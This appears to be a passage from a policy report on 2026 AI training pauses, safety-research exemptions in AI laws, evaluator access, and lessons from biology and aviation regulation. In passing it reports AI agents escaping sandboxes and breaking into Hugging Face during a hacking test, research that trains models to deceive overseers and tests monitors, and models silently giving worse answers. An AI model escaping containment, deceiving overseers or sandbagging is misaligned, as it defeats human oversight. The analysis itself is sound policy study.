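The policy advocate Nathan Calvin questions Anthropic's broader direction. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his list, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety framework that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including the delay of Mythos. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up weeks of progress on one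 model while investing in much faster progress on the next. How much time safety research gets depends on the combined effect.

Anthropic tells those who want a bigger slowdown that a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race across the whole field takes coordination between governments and industry. It wants a verifiable mechanism for that coordination as soon as possible. Altman defended OpenAI's pause in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), saying the company had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment.

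### Why these cases cannot settle the question

No similar company had the same incidents and kept going at full speed, so there is no comparison group. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have put more people on security after the summer whether or not they paused any training, because the incidents were embarrassing and public. In April, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to safety-related work without announcing a training pause. Some of what the companies achieved during the slowdowns may therefore have been due more to alarm than to the extra time.

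Even with a comparison group, the effect would be hard to detect. In Gan's scenario, a complete two-week halt at the start, while safety research continues at its usual pace, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73.6 percent. The real slowdowns were mostly partial, and nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe that accurately.

The original schedules are also private, so outsiders cannot confirm that pretraining would otherwise have started in November, or tell how much the earlier pauses delayed any model.

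The companies also decide when to report. In mid-August, Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Two weeks later, it revealed that it had kept higher-risk training environments paused for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first would have thought Anthropic's training was continuing as normal. OpenAI described the October restart three weeks after it happened.

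One reason to trust the companies' accounts is that they include a good deal that is unflattering. Anthropic volunteered that its spring effort had missed evaluations, and OpenAI published how agents had escaped its sandboxes. Zvi, who often criticises both companies, has found their risk reports enlightening and sometimes embarrassing for the companies. But outsiders can't tell from these admissions how many hours of safety research the companies gained or lost during a pause.

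Before a pause begins, a company could give independent evaluators its training schedule and a list of the safety experiments under way. The evaluators could then record how many of those experiments continued, how many staff and chips moved to safety work, and when each team returned to its previous work. Both companies have committed to embedding outside evaluators who could in principle do this. According to Zvi, though, the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

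## How rules on AI can obstruct safety research

During the slowdowns of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which safety experiments would continue. Legislators who want safety research to continue during a slowdown have to define it in advance, in a law that may stay in force for years, and a poor definition could stop work they meant to protect.

Rules on AI could obstruct safety research in several ways. Safety researchers often provoke dangerous behaviour in models, or deliberately train it into them, so a rule against the behaviour can also apply to the people who study it. Small research groups have no revenue over which to spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff. Outside researchers depend on AI companies for access to their models, and a company worried about its legal position may restrict it. Writing reports for regulators may also take time that the same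 people would otherwise spend on research.

The claim that rules burden safety research more than product work is still a conjecture, since no published study appears to have measured it. The texts of the laws and the experience of outside researchers show where it is plausible. So far, companies' own access policies look like a bigger obstacle to safety research than legislation.

### What the laws exempt

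The table covers the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | University research | Non-profit research | A company's own safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt before release, or if the model serves only science | Same as for universities | Same in principle, but unclear for models in internal use |
| SB 53 | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |
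| RAISE Act | Exempt at accredited institutions in New York | No exemption | No exemption |

The EU AI Act's research exemptions depend on the purpose of the work, regardless of who does it. According to *Recital 25*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the Act does not apply to models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also does not apply to research and testing on a future product until the company puts that product on the market or into service.

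If Chen and colleagues had run their study of automated researchers in Europe, the small models they trained to resist jailbreaks would probably have been exempt from the EU AI Act, because they existed only for the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8, which did the research, is a commercial product, and such products stay subject to the Act when someone uses them for research. The Act would have placed little burden on the researchers, because the main duties fall on Anthropic as the model's provider.

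Unreleased models are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives a simple version of the rule, in which the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before release. But a company may use an unreleased model internally for months, both to write product code and to study alignment. That could count as putting the model into service, and the company could hardly claim to use the model only for science. The rules on testing in real-world conditions also still apply, which would affect a study that tested an experimental agent on real users.

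Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act exempts safety research as such. SB 53 has no exemption even for universities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its current form, exempts academic research on AI at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and also Empire AI, a computing consortium for New York researchers. The AI Alliance complained in its *RAISE Act campaign* that an earlier version of the act had no exception for research and development or for internal use, and the final version has neither.

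In practice this matters little to most researchers. Both laws apply only to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, which is more computing power than a university or a safety non-profit is likely to afford. The laws probably also exclude a small group that only fine-tunes (further trains) somebody else's open-weight frontier model, because they define a developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. That definition matters because both laws add the original training run to any later fine-tuning when they count operations, which could put the fine-tuned model over the threshold.

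Most of the duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report when they release a model, tell the state about serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law requires anyone to get permission for an experiment.

### Provoking dangerous behaviour

Both American laws make some allowance for research that provokes the behaviour they target. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a researcher can train a model to deceive its overseers, test whether a monitor catches it, and have nothing to report if the model succeeds. Under AGORA's *California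 SB 53* (2025) and the New York bill, giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so an outside test does not trigger the reports due at release.

The allowance covers only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill when they broke into Hugging Face. If a model deceived its developer during a test like that, the developer might have to report it, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. That seems reasonable, since regulators most need to hear about behaviour that nobody was looking for, and the rules require a report rather than impose a ban. But a cautious lawyer might still advise researchers to describe every test as a search for all kinds of misbehaviour, which would make the distinction between deception tests and other tests useless.

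Researchers have had more trouble with the companies' terms of use. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output, which those terms usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reported that developers often claimed to support independent research but did not clearly state when red-teaming was acceptable. Researchers feared losing their accounts, which they needed for much of their other work. Many hesitated to test OpenAI's models even though the company often enforced its policy loosely. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download and test them on their own machines without risking an account.

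If researchers chose models this way, they learned less about the most capable commercial ones. But the evidence consists of themes from conversations among researchers in 2024, with no count of suspended accounts or abandoned studies.

Safeguards against misuse cause a similar problem. Defenders and attackers can ask the same question about how to make a computer attack more reliable, so a filter has to block both or allow both unless the company knows who is asking. The same problem arises in biology. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Researchers without such an agreement have to work with the safeguards on.

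In 2026, Anthropic reduced its cyber safeguards, but only for chosen partners. Nobody seems to have counted how many legitimate safety studies the safeguards for everyone else have blocked. Researchers can at least see when a model refuses, but a policy Anthropic has since withdrawn let its models silently give worse answers, which might have spoiled a study's data without anyone noticing.

The companies also have good reasons to limit access. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But a company that gives ten small groups access to an unreleased model without safeguards relies on the security of all ten.

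### Fixed costs and paperwork

Suppose that complying with a law costs every organisation $1 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while a research group with a budget of $5 million would spend 20 percent. A law without a threshold could close a small group while barely affecting a large company. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small research groups almost all of this cost. Groups that work with a regulated company may still bear some of it if the company makes them meet its security and confidentiality standards.

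The paperwork falls mainly on large developers. Under both laws, they must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. For each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Roughly every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

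Complying should not take many researchers away from their work, because the big developers already published frameworks and assessments voluntarily. A company can include the required information in the system card it publishes with a model anyway. Morrison Foerster found that the two states require identical frameworks and reports, so one set of documents should mostly work for both.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its own safety framework. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". It is also some evidence of duplicated work, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how many hours the compliance framework took or whether safety researchers wrote it.

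While the EU was drafting its code of practice for advanced models, one industry submission objected that reports every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers to redundant documentation. It also opposed a requirement to give outside evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, so protecting safety research was evidently not its only aim.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Staff who run those tests would be doing safety work,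 but if they repeat the same tests on every model, they would have less time to invent better ones.

How much lost safety research is acceptable depends on what else the rule does. In Gan's scenario, a rule that halved the speed of capability research would do harm overall only if paperwork took up more than about a third of safety researchers' working time, assuming their pace falls in proportion to the time lost. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not limit the speed of capability research, so only the benefits of disclosure can make up for whatever research time they take up.

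### How audits give researchers access

Rules can also help outside researchers. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires independent outside evaluation of the most advanced models, and the drafters kept this requirement after discussions about removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025).

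*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions to the outside evaluation requirement. A developer can skip the evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators would weaken the requirement, which gives governments and funders a reason to train more.

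The American laws are less strict. Large developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and state how much outside evaluators contributed to assessing each model. They could report that they used no outside evaluators, but might use some to avoid the embarrassment of saying so.

Demand for outside safety work is growing. Between March and early November 2026, METR published eight reviews, evaluations and stress tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, risk reports and safeguards. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

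The quality of evaluators' access has improved too. In 2023 METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 before its release, but said it could not reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

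Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

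These terms came out of a dispute. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals.

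One proposal under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a large loss for such a small field, because a group like METR learns a good deal by comparing companies.

Evaluators also have a reason to avoid offending developers, who decide whether to let them in. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that when drafting, editing and redacting, they considered the risk that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

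Evaluators can also depend on AI companies financially. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two firms also run a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

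The companies agreed to this embedded access voluntarily, after public incidents and under pressure from evaluators. This case therefore shows that audits can produce data and access for safety research, but it hardly shows that laws have done so yet. A law could make the access harder to withdraw and let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

### From safe harbour to selected partners

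The 2024 safe-harbour proposal asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who tested their models in good faith. It was for researchers in general, including those who were unknown to a company and whose findings might embarrass it.

The EU code comes closest to adopting it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign to give independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The companies also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, over testing or publication, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

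That is generous, but the company still selects the evaluators, using its own published criteria. A doctoral student who tests a model through an ordinary account gets no protection unless the company accepts her as an evaluator. The code also does not cover companies that have not signed it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain nothing similar. Their evaluation clauses protect a developer that hands over a model, but not the outsider who tests it. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act does not.

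A few selected groups can therefore see far more in 2026 than was proposed in 2024, while most other researchers still depend on a company's goodwill. Deep access for a few is better for investigating a particular company's safeguards, but researchers are more likely to find problems that nobody thought to investigate if protection is broad. The 2024 paper's example was an artist whose tests helped show that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and he would have been an unlikely choice for an official evaluator.

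### Writing a safety exemption

A law that stopped capability research, or made companies wait before using a new model for it, would need a stronger exemption than any of these, because it would halt experiments rather than require reports about them. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work under its 14-day waiting period.

Legislators could exempt certain institutions, as New York does with accredited universities. Inspectors can easily check accreditation. But such an exemption would cover a professor's capability research and leave out METR and companies' own safety teams, who have the best access to new models.

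An exemption based on purpose covers more of the people it should, but it is harder to apply because one experiment can serve both safety and capability research. Repairing RL environments, for example, can serve both. Under the EU's "sole purpose" wording, such work might have to stop. A "primary purpose" test would let it continue, but a company could easily stretch the test. Copying the phrase from SB 53 and the RAISE Act would exempt capability research too, because those laws apply it to "developing or evaluating" a model.

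It might be better to regulate how companies use the results. A company could run any experiment that it registers as safety work, but would have to keep the resulting weights, code and training data out of capability research until the restriction ended. It would then gain much less from labeling capability research as safety work. Some knowledge could still reach capability research, because researchers remember what they learn and talk to their colleagues. The company would also need a way to apply an urgent safety fix to a model already in use, and somebody would have to confirm that the fix was not mainly a capability upgrade.

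Embedded evaluators could do that, as long as the company does not choose them or control what they see. They would have to work quickly, because a five-day approval process would use up more than a third of a 14-day wait. Alternatively, researchers could file a short description and begin at once. Evaluators would later inspect a sample of the experiments, and the regulator would fine companies for false labels.

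In Gan's scenario, a year's pause that exempts safety research keeps most of its benefit even if a fifth of the computing power meant for that research secretly advances capability, but loses all of it if safety research stops. By this estimate, an exemption that companies sometimes abuse is far better than none. Gan may understate the damage, though, because he measures abuse in computing power, and a company could use a few small experiments labeled as safety research to find an idea that speeds up everything it does after the pause.

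## Whether restrictions in biology and aviation held up safety work

American restrictions on virus research, gene splicing and aircraft design all affected people who were trying to reduce the danger that the restriction was meant to address. We now know how each restriction ended, but not always whether it did more good than harm.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. In 2011 two studies produced a form of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. The outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS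 viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air.

This definition depended on what an experiment would produce, regardless of its purpose. That caused a problem for research on MERS, a coronavirus that has killed many people in the Middle East. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so one way to test vaccines and drugs in animals is to adapt the virus until it makes mice ill. The pause covered this work because the adapted virus is more harmful to a mammal, even though the purpose was to find treatments.

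HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a Q&A from the US health department, says that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. NIH then wrote to ask the lead researchers whether the pause applied to their experiments. Research under government contract had to stop, while researchers with grants were only asked to pause voluntarily. But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* said that grant holders would get no continuation funding for the affected work, so the request became harder to refuse as their money ran out.

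Discover reports that 21 studies lost funding. Before the pause ended, NIH let about half of them resume, including work on mouse models of MERS. Some influenza and MERS studies were still on hold when NIH lifted the pause in 2017.

The restrictions disrupted influenza surveillance less, because the government had considered it in advance. Laboratories could continue to collect and test natural viruses, study isolated genes and run computer models, but they could not alter a natural strain to find out which mutations would make it more dangerous. Supporters of gain-of-function research consider that kind of experiment part of surveillance, since they might learn from it which mutations to look for.

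The government also exempted research "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The head of the funding agency had to approve each case in writing, a demanding procedure for an ordinary laboratory project. Officials expected to finish their review in 12 months, but the review and the pause lasted about three years.

NIH lifted the pause when the health department released a framework for reviewing risky proposals case by case. Under the framework, both the funding agency and a department-level group weigh each proposal's scientific merits and potential benefits. Researchers could again get funding for this work, but only after a more demanding review.

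Defenders of the pause could accept that some of the research was useful. A laboratory accident with a virus that spreads easily between people could start a pandemic, and the incidents of 2014, some involving anthrax, had shown that even government laboratories make serious mistakes. The absence of a pandemic from this kind of research before the pause is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each of the 21 projects had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would be alarmingly high, there would have been a 94 percent chance of three years without one.

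The pause may also have covered too little. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, describes an EcoHealth Alliance proposal to insert pieces of bat coronaviruses into MERS and test whether the resulting viruses could infect animal and human cells. NIH staff flagged the proposal, but they and a review committee decided that the pause did not apply. The definition that had stopped work on mouse models therefore allowed experiments that critics thought the pause was meant to stop.

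### Recombinant DNA and the polyoma experiment

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a tumour virus with DNA that could enter common gut bacteria. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg dropped the experiment and, as Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* recounts, helped persuade other scientists to observe a moratorium on such work. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with physical containment, in secure laboratories, and biological containment, using bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

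NIH turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976. Low-risk experiments could take place on an open bench. Work with animal tumour viruses needed a P-4 laboratory, the most secure kind, with airlocks, decontamination systems and sealed cabinets that researchers could reach into only through attached gloves.

The rules rested on guesses about a danger nobody had measured. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH designed an experiment to measure part of it. They would put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and see whether mice exposed to the bacteria became infected. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so if recombinant bacteria could spread a tumour virus, this experiment had a good chance of showing it.

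Since the experiment involved a tumour virus, it needed a P-4 laboratory, and NIH did not have one ready when it issued the rules. Time's *Doomsday*, from 1977, described two that were "almost ready", one of them a trailer at NIH's headquarters. Researchers expected to begin some "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses there that summer. Judging by those dates, the containment rules held up this kind of research by about a year, even when its purpose was to test whether the rules were necessary. Rowe and Martin's group did not publish its results until 1979, although the lack of a laboratory was probably not the only reason.

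Mice that swallowed bacteria carrying the virus's DNA, or were injected with them, did not become infected. Some injections of purified DNA did infect mice, but far less effectively than the virus itself. So putting the DNA into bacteria seemed to make it much less dangerous.

The polyoma results strengthened the case for loosening the rules further, but they can't have been the main reason for looser rules, because NIH had already completed a major revision in December 1978. From then on NIH revised the rules about every three months and paid for further experiments to assess the risks. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, estimated that the controversy had taken up a third to a half of his working hours between 1976 and 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

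In hindsight, the strictest rules seem to have guarded against a danger that was small or absent. That was much less clear in 1976, and the sealed cabinets would have been valuable if the mice had become infected. The rules probably also helped politically. Some university towns were threatening to ban all recombinant DNA work, and credible national rules gave them less reason to do so. If the alternative was a patchwork of local bans, delaying one experiment by a year did little harm by comparison.

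Some critics objected to who made the rules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against regulation by NIH, which was also the main funder of the research. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that many scholars of science have since criticised Asilomar as insular. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest when it interprets its own safety exemption.

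### Safety equipment for small aircraft

The aviation case involves permanent rules rather than a pause, and the safety work is much easier to identify. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a small aeroplane before anyone can manufacture it for use in the United States. Later changes to that design, including those that make the aeroplane safer, usually need a further approval called a supplemental type certificate.

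The standard example is the angle-of-attack indicator, which shows the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wing stalls, or suddenly loses lift, and the pilot can lose control. Loss of control accounts for 40 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation (roughly, all civil flying except the airlines), according to AOPA, an association of private pilots. Military aircraft had used the indicators for years, but AVweb's *FAA Streamlines Angle of Attack Indicator Certification* reported that the effort and cost of approval had limited their use in small aircraft.

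The problem went beyond a single instrument. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, cites two FAA-sponsored studies from 2009 and 2013. They raised concerns that the rules were based on outdated technology and that new designs that could improve safety were difficult and slow to certify. An owner who couldn't get a better instrument approved at a reasonable price could legally keep flying with the old one.

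The FAA simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators in February 2014. Under the new process, a manufacturer had to build the device to an industry standard and send a letter certifying that it had (Aviation Across America, *FAA Clears Path for AOA Installation in GA Aircraft*, 2014). One FAA office in Chicago handled all the applications. FAA (2022) says that the indicators have become increasingly popular in small aircraft, mainly because of this policy, and that owners have more affordable ones to choose from, but it gives no sales figures.

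In 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other "non-required safety enhancing equipment", or NORSEE, such as traffic warnings and fire extinguishing systems. Rosen Sunvisor Systems got its first NORSEE approval in a month and a half, whereas its supplemental type certificates typically took one and a half to two years. The founder of AeroVonics, which makes a two-inch cockpit display, estimated that the new process cut the cost of developing the product and bringing it to market by about 90 percent, but he could not say that it was faster.

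Even so, the effect was small at first. By February 2019, the FAA had issued only about a dozen NORSEE approvals, some of them for tablet mounts and USB chargers (FAA, 2019). The official in charge ran the programme part-time, and about half of his applicants had never dealt with the FAA. A NORSEE approval also doesn't cover installation, which may still need a separate certificate if it is a major change to the aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals*.

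The FAA chose which devices to include based on what would happen if they failed. If an extra instrument stops working, the pilot still has the required ones. A multi-axis autopilot moves the controls, so a fault could crash the aeroplane, and the FAA kept the full approval process for such autopilots. This division is sensible, but it excludes some of the devices that could prevent the most accidents.

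The FAA's rewrite of Part 23, its design rules for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats, was more ambitious. Since August 2017 the rules have stated the required result and let manufacturers propose how to achieve it. For example, one rule about clear instrument markings replaced 32 detailed ones. The Federal Register's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) says the change maintains the old level of safety and raises it for loss of control and icing.

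Approvals may have become slower at first. One applicant told GAO that the FAA took two years to accept its method of showing compliance, and staff at one FAA office said an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before. The FAA accepted its first set of industry standards in May 2018 and then ruled on no others until September 2020, partly because it had reassigned the person who coordinated the reviews. By July 2020 it had certified no new aeroplanes under the rules, though it had approved 11 modifications to existing ones. Some new products, such as electronic displays that replace failure-prone vacuum instruments, could well make older planes safer.

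Approval times have since fallen. But in March 2025 the FAA told GAO that very few aircraft certified under the new rules were in service, and that it would probably be quite some time before the agency could compare their safety with that of older designs. More than seven years after the rules took effect, there was still no good evidence on whether they had prevented accidents.

Taylor and Dinh (2015) concluded in *The Economic and Safety Impacts of Performance-Based Regulation and Consensus Standards* that flexible rules remove an obstacle to new safety features but don't by themselves give manufacturers a reason to develop them.

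Certification also has a strong defence. Around 2002, manufacturers were selling two-seat "fat ultralights" that were too heavy for the ultralight exemption and impractical to certify under Part 23. No design standards applied to them, their pilots flew without required training, and accidents were increasing. In 2004 the FAA closed this gap in the rules with a new category of light aircraft and industry-written standards, without imposing the full certification process. Nobody knows how many crashes the full process has prevented in other aircraft, because the unsafe designs it rejected or discouraged never flew in large numbers.

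### What carries over to AI

Aviation is a useful guide to how AI rules should treat small safety improvements. A licensing system that required fresh approval for every change to an AI model would keep a faulty model in operation while the developer waited for permission to fix it. Regulators could reduce this problem by using the FAA's test of what happens if the improvement fails. For example, a monitor that reads a model's output and alerts staff is like an extra instrument, since the other safeguards still work if it breaks. Retraining the model to behave better is more like fitting an autopilot, because it changes the system itself and could introduce new faults.

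The polyoma experiment shows why secure facilities should be built before a rule requires them. A rule that allows dangerous research only under strict containment effectively bans it until somebody builds the containment, as some of OpenAI's researchers found in August 2026. A government that expects to order a pause on AI development could fund secure computing for safety researchers beforehand.

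The gain-of-function exception would be much too slow for the AI rules now under discussion. If an agency head had to approve each experiment, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days could easily end before the decision arrived. Given the overrun, someone who supports a one-year pause on AI should also consider whether they would still support it if it lasted three years, particularly if the safety exemption were narrow.

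Commercial pressure is far stronger in AI. The gain-of-function pause and the recombinant DNA rules mostly affected scientists who depended on government grants, so NIH could enforce them by withholding money. Frontier AI developers have their own money and expect to earn a great deal from more capable models. They also have a reason to describe capability research as safety research, whereas a virologist had less to gain from misdescribing an experiment. In aviation, the profit motive helped safety work because manufacturers wanted simpler approval to sell more safety equipment. Companies that sell tools for monitoring AI might lobby for similar rules, but the largest developers have much more at stake in capability research.

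AI safety work also varies more in how easily outsiders can recognise it. An angle-of-attack indicator clearly makes an aircraft safer without making it more powerful, and some AI safety work, such as protecting a model from theft, is nearly as clear-cut. Other work, such as training a model to deceive its overseers, resembles gain-of-function research because researchers deliberately create the danger they want to prevent. During the gain-of-function pause, the government had no good way to separate such experiments by purpose, and it eventually judged them one at a time.

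The polyoma experiment's result was also easy to interpret, an advantage AI researchers mostly lack. The mice either became infected or did not, and polyoma was a reasonable stand-in for other tumour viruses. A small AI model trained to misbehave may be a poor stand-in for a much more capable one. Regulators who want to loosen AI rules as evidence comes in, as NIH did with its own rules every three months, will therefore find it harder to decide which results should count.

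## How firm size and profit affect safety spending in other industries

People make similar assumptions about airlines, power companies, banks and factories, expecting large, regulated firms to be the most careful. Economists have studied these industries for decades, and the industries have far longer accident and injury records than AI does.

The assumption that large firms are safer mixes up size, profitability and competition. Size is how much a firm owns or sells, profitability is how much it earns on its sales, and competition is how easily a rival can take its customers or beat it to a new product. A firm's size often doesn't match its profitability or the competition it faces. A large airline can lose money for years, while a small firm with a good patent can be very profitable and have no competitors. A frontier AI developer can be very large, unprofitable and under intense competition.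 If profit makes firms careful, such a developer may be less careful than people would expect from its size.

### How much a firm can lose

The best-known argument for large firms is that they are better able to pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He can lose at most $30,000, so he treats the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm.

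In the simplest version of the model, a firm cares only about its expected costs and has to pay for any harm it causes, up to everything it owns. It chooses an amount of care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause a loss L, the best amount of care for society is the one that minimises x + p(x) × L. A firm with assets A instead minimises:

x + p(x) × min(L, A)

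Here min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. When the assets are smaller, the victims bear the rest of the loss, and the firm ignores that part when it decides how careful to be.

As an invented example, suppose a firm's yearly chance of an accident is 1 percent if it spends nothing on safety, and 1 percent divided by (1 + x) if it spends x million dollars. The firm's cheapest choice is then to spend √(0.01 × min(L, A)) − 1 million dollars, with L and A also in millions, or nothing if that is negative. The table compares a serious industrial accident that costs $10 billion with a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

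| Firm's assets | Care if the loss is $10 billion | Chance of accident | Care if the loss is $100 trillion | Chance of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | nothing | 1% | nothing | 1% |
| $2.5 billion | $4 million | 0.2% | $4 million | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | $9 million | 0.1% | $9 million | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | $9 million | 0.1% | $99 million | 0.01% |
| Best for society | $9 million | 0.1% | $999 million | 0.001% |

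For the industrial accident, care increases with firm size only until the firm owns enough to pay for all the damage. For the catastrophe, the trillion-dollar firm is much more careful than the others but still spends only a tenth of what it should. Spending another $900 million a year would reduce the expected harm to the world from $10 billion to $1 billion. The firm doesn't spend it because its own expected loss would fall by only $90 million.

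The model therefore supports the belief that larger firms are more careful, but it gives no reason to think that even the largest is careful enough. It also considers only money. Executives would die too if their company's AI killed everyone, which presumably gives most of them another reason to be careful. That reason may not be enough, since the companies in Gan's race model also count their own losses and still go too fast.

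Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on a dangerous activity at all. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because others would bear most of the loss.

Safety spending also depends heavily on the liability rule. The calculations above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard frees them from liability altogether. In the invented example, with the standard set at the best level for society, any firm worth more than $2.5 billion would spend the full $9 million to avoid liability for the industrial accident. For the $100 trillion catastrophe,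 a firm would need more than $25 trillion in assets before meeting the standard was worth the money, and no company is close to that. A negligence rule also requires courts to know how much care is enough, and nobody yet knows that for frontier AI.

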